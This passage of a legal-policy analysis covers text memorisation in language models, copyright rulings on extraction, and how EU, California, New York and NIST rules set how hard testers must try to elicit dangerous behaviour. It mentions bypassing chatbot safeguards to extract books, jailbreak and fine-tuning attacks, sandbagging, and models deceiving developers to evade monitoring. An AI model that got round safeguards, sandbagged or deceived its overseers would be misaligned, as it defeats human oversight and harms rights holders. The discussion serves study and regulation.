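|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
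| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, so training on a book doesn't necessarily mean memorising it. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, even though it had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from its book collection. Copyright protects each work separately, so a low average over nearly 200,000 books doesn't help Orwell's publisher.

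Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after the Llama models' training to check that they were not counting lucky guesses. From one of these books, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the models reproduced only the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Of the other passages, the one most likely to be reproduced had a chance of about 1 in 10 quadrillion. Coincidence is therefore not a plausible explanation when a passage has a chance of 1 in 1,000.

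The test can still miss memorised text. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50-token openings, and nearly 80 per cent when given 800-token openings. But a user who wanted to extract the whole novel with the longer openings would already need to have much of it.

That objection does not apply to *Harry Potter*. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", Llama 3.1 70B wrote out almost the entire 304-page book, with a 99.2 per cent match to the original. The researchers supplied only six tokens of the novel and the chapter numbers, so the output was far longer than the prompt, which is the idea behind the adversarial compression ratio. They used beam search, which tracks several possible continuations and picks the one with the highest overall probability.

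Beam search also complicates counting attempts. A 50-token passage with a 1 in 1,000 chance under ordinary sampling may still be more likely than any other continuation. Lemley and Cooper point out that beam search will often return such a passage on the first attempt. Someone who has downloaded the weights can choose beam search, but a chat user has to accept whatever method the company uses.

### Commercial chatbots

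Companies that host their own models add refusal training and filters to stop them from reproducing books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems in August and September 2025. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, their best results were:

| Model | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? | Share of the book extracted |
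|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

The score counts only long stretches of nearly identical text. Each figure comes from a single run, with different settings for each model, so Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the models. They tested 11 books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered no more than 10 per cent of the text.

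The high scores prove that the first three models had memorised most of the book. GPT-4.1's low score is inconclusive, because the run ended when the model refused to continue after the first chapter. A refusal may protect the developer against a claim about outputs, but it does not show what the weights contain.

### What have courts decided?

GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. On 11 November 2025, Munich Regional Court I ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics. Simple prompts had been enough to make the models output the lyrics, and the court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for those outputs.

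The court accepted that developers could use the EU's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, to assemble training data. But *Lost in (incidental) memorization* (Wyczik, 2025) reports that the court also held that the possibility of reconstructing a work from a model's parameters is enough for infringement. A developer can therefore assemble training data lawfully and still infringe copyright through the resulting model. OpenAI's appeal was still pending when Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026.

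Wyczik objects that the court relied on short fragments, such as a 25-word chorus, and calls for statistical evidence that the model repeatedly produces longer passages. That evidence would be better, but a short fragment is still useful. A model that gave each of the 25 words a 50% chance would produce the whole chorus about once in 34 million attempts. If the chorus appears after a simple request for the song, that is good evidence that the model memorised the chorus, but not that it memorised the verses.

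The same court later ruled against Suno, a company whose software generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges again treated memorisation in the model as copying. They compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still contain a recognisable picture or song.

The High Court of England and Wales reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025. It found that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had never contained or stored an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper note that the case involved a different model, different evidence, and images instead of text. Some of the conflict may come from these facts, since one model can memorise a lyric while another does not memorise a photograph. But the two courts, both of first instance,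 also seem to disagree about the law. The Munich court focused on whether someone could get the work out of the model, while the English court gave more weight to how the model represents what it has learned.

In the US case *Kadrey v. Meta*, Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. In June 2025, the judge ruled for Meta on the basis of fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He did not have to decide whether the weights contained copies. According to Ahmed and colleagues, he noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce legally significant amounts of their books. Earlier in the case, he had called it "nonsensical" to argue that the models were infringing adaptations merely because they depended on information from the books.

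Cooper and colleagues' measurements mostly fit the judge's view of the evidence. The plaintiffs' books did not include *Harry Potter*. The Llama models had memorised less than half a per cent of one of them, *Sandman Slim*, and little of most of the others. One exception was *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, since Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of its passages when given longer openings.

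Memorisation differs between models and even between books by one author, so other authors can infer little about their own books from the lack of evidence in *Kadrey*. This variation also makes class actions difficult, because lawyers who represent all authors together have to show that the authors share the same injury. Cooper and colleagues doubt that anyone can show this for memorisation.

The first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union may not settle the matter either. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot's use of news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he considers the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing shows that Gemini's models were trained on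 the articles.

Szpunar adds that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he thinks developers need lawful access to the works, so they may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Szpunar discusses the trained model itself in this hypothetical part of the case, where he calls some of his views provisional (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

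His main advice concerns articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while answering a question, so it does not depend on what the weights contain. He proposes that an answer may infringe if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. The opinion does not bind the Court, whose judges were beginning their deliberations when he delivered it.

### Why does easy extraction matter?

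Under US law, a copy is a material object in which a work is fixed stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper expect American judges to apply this definition to models by asking how easily someone can extract the work.

They use Microsoft Word to explain why mere possibility is not enough. Word supplies every letter and punctuation mark in *Hamlet*, but a user can produce the play with it only by typing it out. To retrieve a saved file, the user needs only its name. Memorisation tests limit the content of prompts for the same reason.

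On this approach, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*, which the researchers could not extract even with thousands of attempts. Books that appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts are harder to classify. Suppose a model produces a page of a novel once in 1,000 attempts and a different text each other time. Nobody would say that the model had stored the other 999 texts. Lemley and Cooper therefore see a case for saying that it also generates the novel's page on the spot, as a video game might generate a new planet when the player arrives.

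Lemley and Cooper also give the best objection to this argument. Each of the other 999 texts may have had a chance of only 1 in 100 million, so another 1,000 attempts would produce 999 new texts and probably the same page of the novel. Training has clearly made the model much more likely to produce that page than any of the other texts. They tentatively conclude that this would still not be a copy in law, although a computer scientist would call it memorisation.

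Ease of extraction also affects who is responsible. If a simple request produces a lyric, the developer can hardly blame the user. If a plaintiff's lawyer runs thousands of prompts to get one infringing page, Cooper and colleagues think the lawyer should bear some responsibility. That argument is weaker for a popular service. If a million people each enter the same opening words once and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of continuing them word for word, about 1,000 people will receive the protected text without trying to extract it.

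The harm also depends on how much effort it takes to extract the text. Somebody looking for a stranger's phone number may be willing to make 1,000 attempts, because a single success is valuable and a call can confirm it. Few people would go to that trouble for a novel they can buy or borrow. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court might treat a copy this hard to extract as trivial. No court has yet done so for a model, and defendants usually lose when they argue that their copying was trivial.

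American copyright law therefore has no explicit equivalent of the "means reasonably likely to be used" test in European data protection law. Judges may still consider similar limits on content and effort when they decide whether a work is fixed, who copied it and whether the copying matters.

### Is the copy there before anyone asks for it?

Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2025) that prompting reveals a memorised text but does not create it. If a model writes out a long passage that was not in the prompt, the passage must have been encoded in the weights, because it could not have been anywhere else. The weights are the same before and after the prompt, so if they contain the passage, they contain it even when nobody is using the model.

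A failed extraction therefore cannot prove that a text is absent, and new methods have repeatedly extracted text that older ones missed. The US Copyright Office goes further than Cooper and Grimmelmann's technical point and reasons that, because weights are fixed in a physical medium, anything they contain is also a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper note that the Office cited no court decision in support.

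Critics dispute either the technical claim or its legal significance. According to Lemley and Cooper, Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan holds information about what somebody saw, but a separate program must interpret it to produce a recognisable image. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction needs no separate program because the model generates the text itself. Careful researchers also check, as in the tests on newly published books, that the prompt did not supply the text.

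Wyczik's argument is based on storage space. By one estimate, a model can memorise 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters. That is far less than its training data, so the model cannot have memorised everything, but it could still have memorised a particular book. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so 450 megabytes would hold more than 1,600 books of that length even without compression. The estimate also comes from experiments on small models and may not apply to large ones.

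Wyczik's legal argument is stronger. He proposes that a copy exists only when people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium. Under this rule, a model would contain a copy of a lyric that it outputs after a simple request, but not of one that only an elaborate attack can extract. American courts have generally refused to require that anyone be able to perceive a copy, which favours Cooper and Grimmelmann. But those cases involved ordinary files and programs, which reproduce the same content every time.

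Lemley and Cooper accept that memorised text is in the weights but deny that this always makes the weights a copy in law. They compare a weakly memorised book to ingredients that yield the book only when somebody combines them correctly. On their view, a court could find that a model contains no copy of a novel it has memorised.

The dispute matters most for models that anyone can download. Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times. If the weights are a copy of *Harry Potter*, each download may have been an infringing distribution of the novel, even if nobody used the model to generate a page of it. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers makes far fewer copies, although its model may have memorised just as much. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly, but they suggest that lawmakers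 might withhold protection from developers who knowingly increased memorisation, for example by repeating particular books in the training data.

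## How much elicitation do AI safety rules require?

Data protection and copyright law predate chatbots, so judges and regulators have had to decide how much effort to extract something from a model should count. Newer AI rules could have specified how hard a developer must try to bring out a dangerous behaviour before releasing a model. Only the European Union's rules come close, and they describe the effort in words, without numbers. California and New York require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, while US federal guidance on misuse is voluntary.

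### What must testers do under the European code?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models because these models could cause harm on a large scale. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, but it doesn't say how hard testers must try. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to assess at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model.

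Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation that minimises under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, the methods that providers already accept as the best. A developer therefore can't defend a weak test by saying that its competitors use the same one.

Testers must also be at least as capable at elicitation as the "misuse actors" in the developer's risk scenario. The elicitation set includes rewording and published jailbreaks if the scenario is about a novice with a chat account, and fine-tuning if it is about a well-funded group that has the weights. Because the developer writes the scenarios, it can include only weak attackers and then run weak tests, unless the regulator objects.

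The same appendix requires tests to match the model's expected use. If the developer is planning or even considering a product that gives the model a web browser, testers must give it one too. They must also copy the tools that others are known to use with similar models, unless the developer can rule out similar use of its own model. The tests therefore also have to account for elicitation by ordinary customers, who may intend no harm but still get more out of a model than its developer did.

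According to the glossary, elicitation is meant to measure the full range of abilities that "can likely be attained". As in data protection law, "likely" excludes methods that are merely conceivable.

Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The amount of testing depends on how much the case for release relies on the safeguards. A developer with a sound inability argument needs little testing, while one that accepts that its model could help make a weapon, and relies on classifiers to prevent it, needs much more. Developers must also consider how likely a safeguard is to become less effective.

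Under Appendix 3.4, testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to its gradients and internal activity. They also need enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores, as refusals did for gpt-oss in biology. The appendix considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but that includes designing and debugging the tests, which may leave much less time for elicitation.

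No clause sets a number of attempts or a maximum probability of harm. Developers decide whether the risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin for errors, including under-elicitation. When setting the margin, they should consider how accurate similar past assessments were.

Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. A developer can skip this step if it finds no suitable evaluator, or if the model is similar to a "safe reference model" and scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. The reference model can predate the code, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model's evaluation may therefore not have met the code's standard.

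### How binding is the code?

The code is voluntary, but the EU treats following it as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they may show this by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

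Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

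Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these decisions. The first objection is fair, since the code has no stopping rule. The second is too strong for companies that have signed the code, because they must tell the AI Office how they elicited and scored the model, supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and keep a record of key decisions that the Office can request.

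Signatories must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. This partly answers Stein-Perlman's criticism that companies don't say which results would change their verdicts. The public may not see these conditions, however, because companies need to publish only a summary, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risks.

### What would a numerical limit look like?

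The code does specify the resources of one kind of attacker. Companies must protect their weights against "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines as groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on one operation. Such a group already has major cyberattack infrastructure but no access to the company.

This definition covers the theft of weights, not how hard testers must try to elicit a behaviour, but it could be adapted into a budget B for the template of bounded claims. Ten people working 160 hours a month for three months work 4,800 hours in total, while five testers working eight hours a day for 20 business days work 800. If the testers find nothing, that is weak evidence about what the larger group could do, although testers who start with an unguarded model save the time that attackers would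 spend on jailbreaks.

A fixed budget would let two laboratories test the same claim and compare their results, but it could be too low. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with several million dollars for computing alone. And as AI makes attacks cheaper, a million euros will buy more elicitation each year, so regulators would have to keep revising the budget.

### Is foreseeable misuse the same as likely misuse?

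The AI Act uses another phrase, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", in its rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. The phrase means using a system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers will have to assess the risks of such misuse, but this duty does not yet apply.

A use can be foreseeable without being likely. The maker of a hiring tool can foresee that a manager will someday use it to choose whom to dismiss, even if few managers ever do. In this respect the phrase covers more than "means reasonably likely to be used". But it describes what people might do with a system, not how hard they would try. A provider can foresee that somebody will try to jailbreak a model without foreseeing which jailbreak will work, so testers can't derive a budget or a list of methods from the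 phrase alone.

### What do California and New York require?

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York amended its law in March 2026 to align it with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws put their main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

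The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. California law imposes essentially the same duty. Neither law requires a particular level of elicitation, so a developer whose framework calls only for asking the model plain questions can comply by doing that and reporting the results honestly.

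The laws can still penalise weak testing. If a developer's framework promises that testers will fine-tune the model as an attacker would, the developer breaks the law by skipping this step. METR (2025) has published a sample framework that combines requirements from the EU code and SB 53. A company that adopted the code's elicitation standard in such a framework could be liable in California for failing to meet it.

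Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. "Our model cannot help make a nerve agent" could be misleading if the developer's only evidence is that the model refused ten requests. But New York exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and it is hard to say what is reasonable without a legal standard for elicitation.

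New York's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some elicitations. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so that part of the definition doesn't cover a model that is dangerous only when an expert guides it. The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, which works as a content limit.

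Developers must report certain safety incidents within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The developer may still have to include the result of such an evaluation in its published summary of risk assessments.

New York opened registration for developers in November 2026. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state's financial services department can also issue detailed rules. Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident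 reporting.

### What does US federal guidance add?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers elicitation by attackers more directly, but its guidance is not binding. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) is a second public draft. Werner (2024) still called it a draft in a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*.

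The draft advises developers to measure misuse risk before deployment and explains why this is difficult. A developer may lack an attacker's time, infrastructure or rare expertise, and imitating an attacker realistically may be dangerous or unethical. The EU code's requirement to match misuse actors raises the same difficulties. A company can match these actors' skill at prompting and fine-tuning, but it usually has to rely on proxy tasks for the physical steps of misuse.

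NIST also points out that harm depends on attackers' motives and resources and society's defences, as well as the model. It considers only the risk that a model adds. An attacker who already has better tools gains little from the model, even if one prompt produces a correct answer.

### One model, different verdicts

The table compares these rules with the data protection test.

| | Data protection test | EU code | AI Act, foreseeable misuse | SB 53 and RAISE Act | NIST draft |
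|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose means count? | Anyone reasonably likely to identify a person, including with hired help | Attackers in the developer's scenarios, and expected users | People whose behaviour the provider can reasonably foresee | The developer decides in its framework | Malicious actors, given their motives and resources |
| What access is assumed? | Whatever those people have or are likely to get | For tests, the version with the fewest safeguards | The system as supplied | The developer decides | Depends on the planned deployment |
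| What probability is tolerated? | An insignificant one, for every person | No figure: the risk must be acceptable, with a safety margin | No figure: the remaining risk must be acceptable | No figure: the laws concern "foreseeable and material" risks | No figure |
| Who has the burden of proof? | The controller | The developer, who must justify release to the AI Office | The provider | The state, which must show a violation | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary |
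| When must the answer be revisited? | Periodically, and as techniques improve | When the case for release weakens, and usually every six months for a company's most capable models | Throughout the system's life | Framework at least yearly, with a new report for each new or substantially modified model | Repeatedly, over the model's life |

Suppose a company releases the weights of a large model that, like the hospital's, would reveal one patient's diagnosis to a former spouse. The model is not anonymous, but it could still be acceptable under the EU code because one leaked diagnosis is not a large-scale risk. A model trained only on chemistry papers with all personal data removed could be anonymous but unacceptable under the code if it helped novices make nerve agents.

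A model that helps criminals carry out large cyberattacks, but only under expert guidance, could fail under the EU code and still fall outside the cyberattack part of New York's definition. A developer could also satisfy both state laws by faithfully following a weak framework, but fall short of the code because its testers never tried fine-tuning.

The verdicts can also differ after release. Suppose researchers publish a new elicitation method that gets dangerous instructions from a model that passed every earlier test. A signatory of the EU code would have to update its report to the AI Office within a reasonable time. In California and New York, the developer would have to review its framework within the year, but it would need to retest the unchanged model only if that framework required it.
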